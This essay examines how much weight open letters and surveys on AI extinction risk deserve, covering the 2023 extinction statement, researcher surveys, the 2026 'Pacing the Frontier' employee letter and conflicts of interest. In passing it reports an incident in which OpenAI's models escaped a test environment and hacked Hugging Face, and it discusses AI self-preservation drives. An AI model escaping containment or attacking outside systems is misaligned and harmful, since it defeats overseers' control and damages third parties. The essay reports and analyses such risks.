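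The people who wanted an actual pause formed their own organisation. Joep Meindertsma founded Pause AI, named after the letter, in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It has since grown into an international movement with local chapters. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder.

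## Why was the extinction statement a single sentence, and did it speak for the field?

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, about two months after the pause letter. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words, so anyone who signed it would have read all of it. Its signatories declare that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", along with work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Surveys suggest that many AI researchers thought such a catastrophe possible, but few considered it their top concern.

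### What the sentence left out

The statement doesn't specify how AI might kill everyone, how likely that is, or what policy should follow. People could therefore sign it whether they feared engineered viruses or machines with goals of their own, and whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. A supporter of a pause could sign beside the head of a company that was training a larger model. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, intended this breadth and told the New York Times that pushing "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that Hendrycks had kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or the remedies.

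The pause letter contained many claims, but the Center asked signatories to agree with only one. Even so, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement without believing that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Schneier (2023) explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had read the sentence as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which seemed to him "a really low bar". After seeing the headlines, he conceded that he should have concentrated on the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

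His reading was defensible. Few people expect a pandemic to kill everyone, so a list that includes pandemics looks like a list of very large disasters. The sentence also compares priorities without mentioning probabilities, so a signatory could think extinction from AI much less likely than nuclear war and still want governments to work on both. The Center blurred this distinction in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which described top AI scientists warning of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

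### Common knowledge among researchers

In a preamble, the Center wrote that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously. In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

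Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory all worry about extinction, and each would say so if sure that three others would too. If each believes that the other nine find the idea ridiculous, all ten keep quiet, and each takes the silence as confirmation. Telling each of them privately that the others are worried may not be enough, because each would have no reason to think the others had been told, and so no reason to expect them to speak. A public list of names lets everyone see who is worried and know that the others have seen it too.

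The credibility at stake here is with fellow researchers. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many expressed concern in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The Center first showed it to a few eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed. Junior engineers who might have hesitated to sign first could do so after Hinton had signed.

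The organisers also wanted to influence people outside the field. In their forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to bring extinction further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming unreasonable. One signatory later commented that they almost always showed a slide with the sentence and some of the names when speaking to charities, business leaders and officials. With that slide, a speaker can show that Hinton and Bengio take the subject seriously, and so needs much less authority of their own.

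However, a list creates common knowledge of a belief only if the people on it hold that belief, and Schneier, for one, did not.

### Who signed, and what could they vouch for?

More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the fake names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

The academic researchers included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Barto and professors at Chinese universities. The press release said they had written the standard textbooks, won Turing Awards and, in Hinton's and Bengio's case, been cited more than any other computer scientists. They could vouch for how AI systems work, how fast the systems were improving and how poorly anyone understood what happens inside them, and rival researchers could check those claims. But the chance of extinction also depends on inventions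 nobody has made yet and on what companies and governments do with them, and success in machine learning doesn't prove that someone can predict either.

The executives who signed included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Others came from Microsoft and Google, but no leaders from Meta signed. The executives had seen unreleased models and knew how much pressure they faced from competitors. Outsiders could not check what they knew, and some critics suspected commercial motives. The Center's web page lists Hassabis and Amodei as "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", although all three ran AI companies. These labels seem to follow research background, so readers cannot use them to separate scientists from executives.

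Among the signatories from other fields were Martin Hellman, who won his Turing Award for cryptography; Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University; and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. They could speak about the other half of the comparison, including what a nuclear war would do and how slowly states agree on limits, but they mostly had to trust the computer scientists about AI. No group could vouch for the whole sentence from its own work. That is a reason to collect signatures from all three groups, but it also means that the 350 signatures were not all independent assessments of the risk.

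The Center's press release put "Top AI Scientists" first, but news headlines often named the companies instead. The New York Times credited "Industry Leaders", and ABC's headline was *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Readers who saw only these headlines would have taken the statement as a warning from business, and might have given no weight to the scientists' independence.

### A warning without a scenario

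On the day of the release, Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, objected that the signatories had not explained how extinction could happen. His comments appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of responses from British academics. Cristianini had worked on the social risks of AI for more than ten years, and he thought the signatories well-intentioned. But he said that unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination certainly would not kill 8 billion people. If the people behind the statement had a specific path in mind, he argued, it was up to them to describe it.

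In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, Cristianini examined eight kinds of risk that the Center for AI Safety listed on its website, separately from the statement, including manipulation of the news and help for oppressive regimes. He could see how weapons might lead to extinction, but not how the others would. Even on weapons, the Center seemed to mean mainly chemical ones, which are already banned. He concluded that the statement left people with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing they could do about it.

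He was in effect holding AI scientists to the standard of their own field, because the statement contains no argument that skeptical researchers could check for mistakes. Members of the public could only decide whether to trust the people who signed it.

In *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, Bova quotes an email in which Hendrycks described "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks", among them bioweapons deadlier than any natural pandemic. Hendrycks left these scenarios out of the statement because people who agreed about the danger disagreed about how it would come about. In the press release, he also argued that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that institutions should be in place before AI caught people off guard in the same way.

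Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, gave the Science Media Centre another defence. He asked readers to imagine many superintelligent aliens with access to the internet. He thought it prudent to treat them as a threat unless we can prove that they could not eliminate us. This moves the burden of proof from the people giving the warning to the people who doubt it. But governments face many possible disasters that they cannot rule out, and Thomas's argument does not help them decide which to put first.

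Hendrycks's reply is better, but it only partly answers the objection. The pathways were the Center's, and nobody who signed the sentence had endorsed them. Readers also supplied scenarios of their own. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a roboticist at the University of Surrey, praised the "document" for being mostly about people misusing AI, with little about AI taking over. The sentence mentions neither misuse nor takeover, so he was probably thinking of the list on the Center's website.

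The press release overstated what the signatures showed when it described the coalition as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. They showed that several hundred informed people were willing to call it one. That is useful testimony, particularly against the belief that only a handful were worried, but Cristianini was right that it is not evidence of how extinction might happen.

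### What researchers told the surveys

The 350 signatories were a small part of the field. The research group AI Impacts found contact details for about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in a single year. Critics of the statement claimed that most other researchers disagreed with it. *Existential Risk*, published by DeepLearning.AI, cites the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who thought a "large, quiet majority" was building useful software, did not share the alarm and believed people could manage the risks.

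Three teams have asked researchers directly for their views. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on the surveys AI Impacts ran in 2022 and 2023. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a much smaller group about the reasons for their views. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) published the newest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, though they collected the answers in the summer of 2024.

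| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, summer 2022 | 738 authors from two leading conferences | 17% | How likely is it that the long-run effect of AI that outperforms humans at every task will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | Median 5%, mean 14%; 48% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues | 15% | The same | Median 5%, mean 9%; 38% said at least 10% |
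| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | 7.6% began it; 4.3% gave usable answers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 authors, graduate students and professionals | About 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

The 2022 figures support Hendrycks. AI Impacts collected them before ChatGPT and either open letter, and nearly half of the respondents already gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Because the answers were anonymous, these researchers could not tell which colleagues agreed with them, and the Center hoped to show them by publishing names. A year of publicity did not make the field more pessimistic. The median estimate of that chance was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell between the last two surveys.

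The 5% is a rough figure, however. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked 1,321 respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%. They asked another 661, randomly chosen, for the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Respondents were apparently reacting to the wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, the only outcome the Center's sentence names.

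Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, those who did might also have been unusually worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large such an effect can be. The audience at a Harvard University event on the subject gave an average answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question, compared with 16.2% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, which could explain some of the gap, but so could the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

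To limit self-selection by people with strong views on AI risk, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the subject in its invitations only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Most convincingly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as the full sample, 5%. Committed campaigners therefore cannot have produced the headline figure, although people who ignored the invitation may still differ in unmeasured ways.

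O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts asked the wrong question, because asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. When O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers name their own greatest worry, the most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 9% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

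Their 3% does not contradict the 5%, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake videos in next year's election. The 3% is also slightly low as a measure of concern about uncontrollable AI, since the team counted another 4% of answers under "alignment and control". AI Impacts in turn criticises the London survey for a response rate of 4%. The London team reports 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire, and both figures are well below AI Impacts' own response rate.

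Manning and Hendrycks were therefore each partly right. Most researchers expected AI to do more good than harm, and their worries were more ordinary, but a large minority, and on some wordings a slim majority, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction at 10% or more. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety. This is the closest any of these surveys came to the Center's sentence, but it is a weaker claim, because someone can want more safety research without ranking AI with nuclear war. Asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current rate, 27% the current rate and 39% faster. No option had a majority, so a statement with a policy on speed could not have spoken for most researchers.

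### Is low concern a matter of unfamiliarity?

Field found that experts clustered into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw future AI as an agent people may not be able to control. The first group tended to know less about AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks. Among those who knew little about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than humans, 41% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with only 15% of those who knew the subject.

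Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. If so, the Center's critics needed to read the arguments more than they needed a scenario. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Selection alone could produce a correlation this weak. About 9% of the respondents worked on AI safety. They knew the vocabulary from their jobs, and many had presumably chosen those jobs because they were worried. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

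Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Sceptics who know the literature well and find it unconvincing may not have bothered to reply, which would make sceptics as a group look less informed than they are. Grace and colleagues found in their larger sample that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of disaster, but the same explanations could apply there.

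People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. 63% of Field's respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea.

Field also ran a small experiment, randomly assigning each respondent one of four texts to read. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' views barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. This is some evidence against ignorance as the main cause, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and reading a short excerpt does not make someone familiar with a literature.

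*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. That 80% share can't be generalised to the field, because the team found many of the 182 people it invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. Academics in the group were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, so a survey's result could depend heavily on how many of each it reaches.

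AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), a study of how 241 AI models answered the extinction question, still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 to represent human researchers.

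## Does it matter when the people giving the warning work for AI companies?

Some headlines in 2023 presented the extinction statement as a warning from business, although academics had signed it too. Company employees later wrote their own warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as a request to the US government. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller firms signed it. They work on AI systems that outsiders have not seen, which is a reason to listen to them. But their employers sell those systems, and some critics think this makes such warnings worthless.

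### What the employees asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Governments and companies may therefore need a way to gain time. But a company or country that slows down alone risks falling behind, and nobody can yet slow everyone at once. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing automated AI development. They did not specify the tools, but one might be a way to check that another country's data centres stay within an agreed limit.

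The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy a GitHub user made that evening. Of these, 533 came from staff at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by early August the software developer Simon Willison put it at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

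Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement that AI company employees had signed, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had also helped shape the wording, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply to CNN, whose story ABC11 carried as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

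The employees who signed wanted to be able to slow AI development later, and had asked for neither an immediate slowdown nor any particular regulation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and that "they don't want a pause". CNN's headline, however, described the employees as "calling for a slowdown", and its story opened with staff urging the government to slow AI development. Engadget ran the story as *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026). The Washington Post's headline, which the Criminal Law Library Blog lists in *Pacing the Frontier*, named OpenAI and Anthropic as the ones asking the government to consider slowing AI down.

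Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his name that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. The organisers had let signatories add an explanation, which the Future of Life Institute had not done with the pause letter, but only 76 of the first 1,171 added one.

The gap between the text and the headlines affects how much credit the signatories deserve. An employee who calls for an immediate slowdown risks delaying the employer's next product and reducing the value of their own shares. Asking the government to help develop tools for a possible future slowdown carries almost no such risk this year. Readers who saw only CNN's headline would have given the signatories credit for a sacrifice they had not offered.

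### The intelligence-explosion paper

On 28 September, 22 authors from universities, research institutes and companies published a longer warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Hinton, Bengio and Barto wrote it with Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and others. All wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*.

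Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, which builds better systems, which add to the workforce again. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers find the easy improvements first. They express the balance between these two effects as a number, r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, progress fades even after AI has taken over all the research. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same speed, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates.

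They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on historical data. If r stayed at that level and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary and describe several possible obstacles. For example, if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion.

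Readers can assess this argument without trusting Pachocki or Clark. A sceptical economist could challenge the data behind r, and the objections would be just as good or bad if all 22 authors worked for Anthropic. The authors' employers matter more for the claim that AI is already taking over AI research, because much of the evidence for it comes from the companies, whose figures on this outsiders have to take largely on trust. For example, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

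Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the data policymakers need exists only inside the companies, and that voluntary reporting is incomplete. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measures to officials and independent auditors. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, is more detailed and includes auditors embedded in the companies and a possible limit on how fast capabilities grow. Officials with audited figures would have less need to judge whether Anthropic's staff are honest.

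### Warnings as marketing

In 2023 critics were already calling such warnings advertising. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, described the extinction statement as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to someone who bluffs before a fight by shouting "hold me back!" If a company warns that its product might end civilisation, investors may conclude mainly that the product is powerful. Even the Future of Life Institute, in *are we close to an intelligence explosion*, tells readers to take insiders' predictions "with a grain of salt", because big companies have an incentive to create hype.

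The charge returned on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it within hours. The blogger Rod Trent wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that Anthropic already had a marketing department, "called 'existential risk'". Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but noted in a newsletter about the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

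Karpf's test is good because it is based on what the speaker gives up. Altman did better on it than Amodei. He said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a share sale means giving up more than signing a statement does, but an executive could have other reasons for doing it, so this is only moderate evidence that Altman meant what he said.

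The charge that these warnings are marketing is also hard to reconcile with an open letter published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" complained that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking about risks. If warnings were simply good advertising, companies would have no reason to stop employees from giving them.

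Both complaints can be right if they concern different kinds of warning. A company may benefit from a vague statement that future AI will be dangerously powerful but be hurt by a specific report that it skipped a safety test. The extinction statement and Pacing the Frontier are both general. Readers who worry that warnings are advertising have reason to give more weight to disclosures that embarrass a particular company, such as OpenAI's admission in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

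### Regulation that protects the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve existing companies. A large company can afford lawyers, auditors and licences whose cost would put a small rival out of business. A rule that slows every company can also keep the current leader ahead.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), Timothy Noah attacked Trump for thinking that AI needed no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Berkowitz suggested that the companies might also be volunteering for restraint to avoid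 a crackdown on terms they didn't choose, because some members of Congress wanted to pause or ban the most advanced AI.

Sacks's test is too harsh. The signatories say that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, and this would be as true for a sincere executive as for a cynical one. A government that wants every country to disarm is not hypocritical for keeping its own army in the meantime. But executives can still do many other things, such as letting in auditors with the power to publish what they find. Amodei compared independent monitoring of Anthropic with banking supervision, and Karpf objects that bank supervisors get results only because the government can impose serious penalties.

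Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its details, and the July signatories gave none. Chan and colleagues conceded that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. They also thought the strictest reporting and auditing duties made most sense for companies at the frontier or above some threshold of capability. Such duties would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic and spare most newcomers, which is roughly the opposite of what the capture theory predicts. A speed limit could let rivals catch up if it applied only to the most advanced systems, but it could preserve Anthropic's lead if it applied to everyone. Critics will have a stronger case about capture when they can point to a clause in a bill that one of these companies asked for.

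### Standing that comes from an employer

Many of the July signatories would fail Bourdieu's condition that a scientist's political authority must come from an autonomous field. The organisers accurately described the signatories as employees of frontier AI companies, since the list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as scientists. Another 267 people signed anonymously, and they contribute only the name of an employer, because readers cannot connect an anonymous signature to a scientific reputation.

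Some of the company researchers who gave the warning earned their standing with peers through work that rivals could examine. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of a 2020 paper on how language models improve with scale, which other researchers have widely used and tested. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, devised training methods that became standard in the field. But companies now keep much of their newest work secret, so a researcher who joined in 2024 may have done excellent work that no rival will ever see. Other researchers would then have little except the employer's name to judge that person by.

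Officials may not care much about the difference. In the press release *STATEMENT*, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed Pacing the Frontier and cited "the serious warnings from the people building" AI. He treated building AI as the qualification. People who cannot assess publications may find a job at OpenAI more convincing than a prize from other scientists.

### Inside knowledge and personal cost

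People inside AI companies see failed tests, work with models months before release, and know how colleagues behave under pressure to ship a product. Much of this never appears in published papers, so ignoring everyone who works for these companies would mean ignoring most people with direct experience of the newest systems.

The Hugging Face incident showed that inside knowledge has limits. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. However, only OpenAI could establish that its models were responsible.

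A statement is also more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. For this reason, courts in many countries accept some second-hand statements as evidence if they were damaging enough to the person who made them. The right-to-warn letter is a clearer example than Pacing the Frontier. Its signatories wanted companies to stop forbidding criticism, set up an anonymous channel for concerns, support open criticism, and promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

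The letter's signatories had reason to be careful. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused even though he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the practice became public, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares. Kokotajlo's refusal is still good evidence of what he believed, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

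Signing Pacing the Frontier in 2026 was much safer than signing the right-to-warn letter in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Neel Nanda of Google signed both letters, as did Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI by 2024 and worked for Anthropic in 2026. Pacing the Frontier had about a hundred times as many signatories as the earlier letter, perhaps partly because so few of them had to defy an employer.

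Jacob Coxon, who had signed in July as an Anthropic employee, resigned in September and said publicly that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Trent quotes him. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and had also signed in July, replied that Coxon was right and estimated the risk at more than 10% within ten years.

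Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Hubinger stayed. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters report, credits both warnings with prompting members of Congress to call for new rules. Resigning gave Coxon a story journalists could tell and removed the suspicion that he was speaking for Anthropic. It also ended his access to Anthropic's systems, so his knowledge of them will go out of date.

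### How much is an interested signature worth?

To see how much commercial ties should affect a reader, suppose the reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and a scientist then signs a statement supporting it. How much the reader's estimate should change depends on how much more likely the scientist was to sign if the claim is true than if it is false.

If 20 of 100 claims of this kind are true, a scientist with nothing to gain who signs 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones will sign 12 true claims and 16 false ones. Since 12 of the 28 signed claims are true, the scientist's signature should raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 20% to 43%.

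Now suppose the signatory works for a company that would gain from regulation whether or not the danger is real. They also sign 60% of the true claims, but they sign 50% of the false ones, a ratio of 1.2. If 20 of 100 claims are true, they sign 12 true claims and 40 false ones, so their signature should raise the reader's estimate that a claim is true from 20% to only 23%.

In this illustration, the commercial interest removes most of the signature's value as evidence, but it doesn't give the reader a reason to be more sceptical than before. The probability would fall below 20% only if the employee were more likely to sign false warnings than true ones. Critics who show that a company profits from a warning give readers a reason to ignore it without showing that it is wrong.

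Many weak signatures could in principle add up to strong evidence if the signatories were independent. Six signatories with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would move the reader about as far as one with a ratio of 3, because 1.2 to the sixth power is about 3, and a thousand would leave almost no doubt. But colleagues at one company share information, leaders and a financial interest. If some of the 533 signatories from Anthropic signed mainly because Amodei had, their signatures add little to his.

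Ignorance can weaken a signature's value as evidence as much as self-interest can. A professor who has no stake in any AI company, and doesn't know what happens inside one, might be equally likely to sign true and false claims about unreleased models. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the signature should not change the reader's view. So a useful witness needs both knowledge of the matter and a reason to stay silent if the claim is false.

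### Executives, salaried researchers and academics

The low ratio fits executives best. They benefit most from investors' excitement and have the most influence over the rules, and in September they also faced a hostile Congress. A general warning from Amodei or Altman should therefore change a reader's view only a little. Executives can make a warning more informative by acting on it, since they have powers that their employees lack. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, which is more informative than his agreement with Amodei's essay. In his comment on Pacing the Frontier, Schulman hoped that companies would start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

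Salaried researchers vary more. Many own shares, so they gain if their company does well, but none individually decides its lobbying. Their signatures are the strongest evidence when their employer was silent or hostile, so each of the 62 signatures from Meta on the first day may be better evidence than one from Anthropic, although the Meta employees had some protection because their chief scientist had signed. Comments on specific work are also more useful than names alone. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of testing what AI systems could do. Other people who run such tests can compare that with their own experience.

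Academics come closest to being disinterested, at least on questions they can study from outside the companies. Hinton left Google before his best-known warnings, and Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities. They have interests too. Bengio leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and would presumably raise money more easily if donors were worried. But neither has a product that would sell better because people feared it.

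It is also becoming harder to tell who is an academic. In the September paper, Anton Korinek listed both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations. Dawn Song appeared only under the University of California, Berkeley, although she had signed Pacing the Frontier two months earlier as a vice president of Meta. Ben Bariach appeared under the University of Oxford, while the July list has a Ben Bariach at Microsoft. None of this was secret, and the Wall Street Journal reported Song's post at Meta. But readers who wanted to discount the company authors could not have identified all of them from the title page.

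A letter written jointly by company scientists and academics can still be better than separate letters. The company scientists can correct outsiders' mistakes about how AI research works, and the academics can refuse to sign claims that merely suit the companies. Readers benefit only if they know who contributed which claims and who pays each author. For decades, medical journals have required authors to declare their financial interests, and the organisers of an open letter could print the same information next to each name.

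### Do audiences discount warnings from companies?

Experiments can measure how much readers discount a warning, but not how much they should. Field's small experiment varied the text that AI experts read, so it cannot isolate the effect of the speaker. A Chinese experiment from April 2026 comes closer to doing so. Meijuan Zhang released its data that June as *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), with a description of the design but no results.

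Each of the 635 participants, adults from an online panel, spent 40 seconds looking at a mock Weibo post about an AI risk (Weibo is a Chinese social network). Zhang randomly varied whether the risk was visible or invisible and who provided the information: scientists, AI companies, the government, traditional media, popular science personalities or an AI. The participants rated how credible the information was, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading. The data can therefore show whether Chinese adults believe a warning more when it comes from scientists than from a company, and whether the warning changes their trust in science.

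About 106 people saw each of the six sources. By the usual standards, comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a modest penalty for companies. Zhang also treated scientists and AI companies as separate sources, whereas Pachocki and Kaplan are both scientists and company officers. To measure the effect of their employment, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same warning from the same scientist and vary only whether the scientist works for a university, works for an AI company that supports the warning, or has just resigned from one.

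## Does a report that makes no recommendations protect scientific authority better than a letter?

The International AI Safety Report probably protects most of its contributors' reputations better than an open letter would, because they can work on it without endorsing every sentence. It gives less protection to Bengio, its chair, who has the final say on the wording and also campaigns publicly for action on AI. Its main readers are officials, so the scientists' credibility with officials is mainly what is at stake, although fellow researchers can check the evidence too.

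### Who writes it and who can change it

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it. The UK government (2025) also agreed to run the secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent international home for the work.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the report. The chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and settles the final wording. Governments that took part in the summit each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the members can't agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can have the objection printed. The writers must say clearly where experts disagree, and they may not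 recommend policies.

Many panel members are government officials. In 2025, the American member worked at the Department of Commerce, and the British member was chief scientific adviser to the technology ministry. Governments can therefore object to the text through the members they chose, but no government can veto a sentence.

One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, has publicly used the right to object. In an appendix to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. The contents pages of the two later editions list no such appendix.

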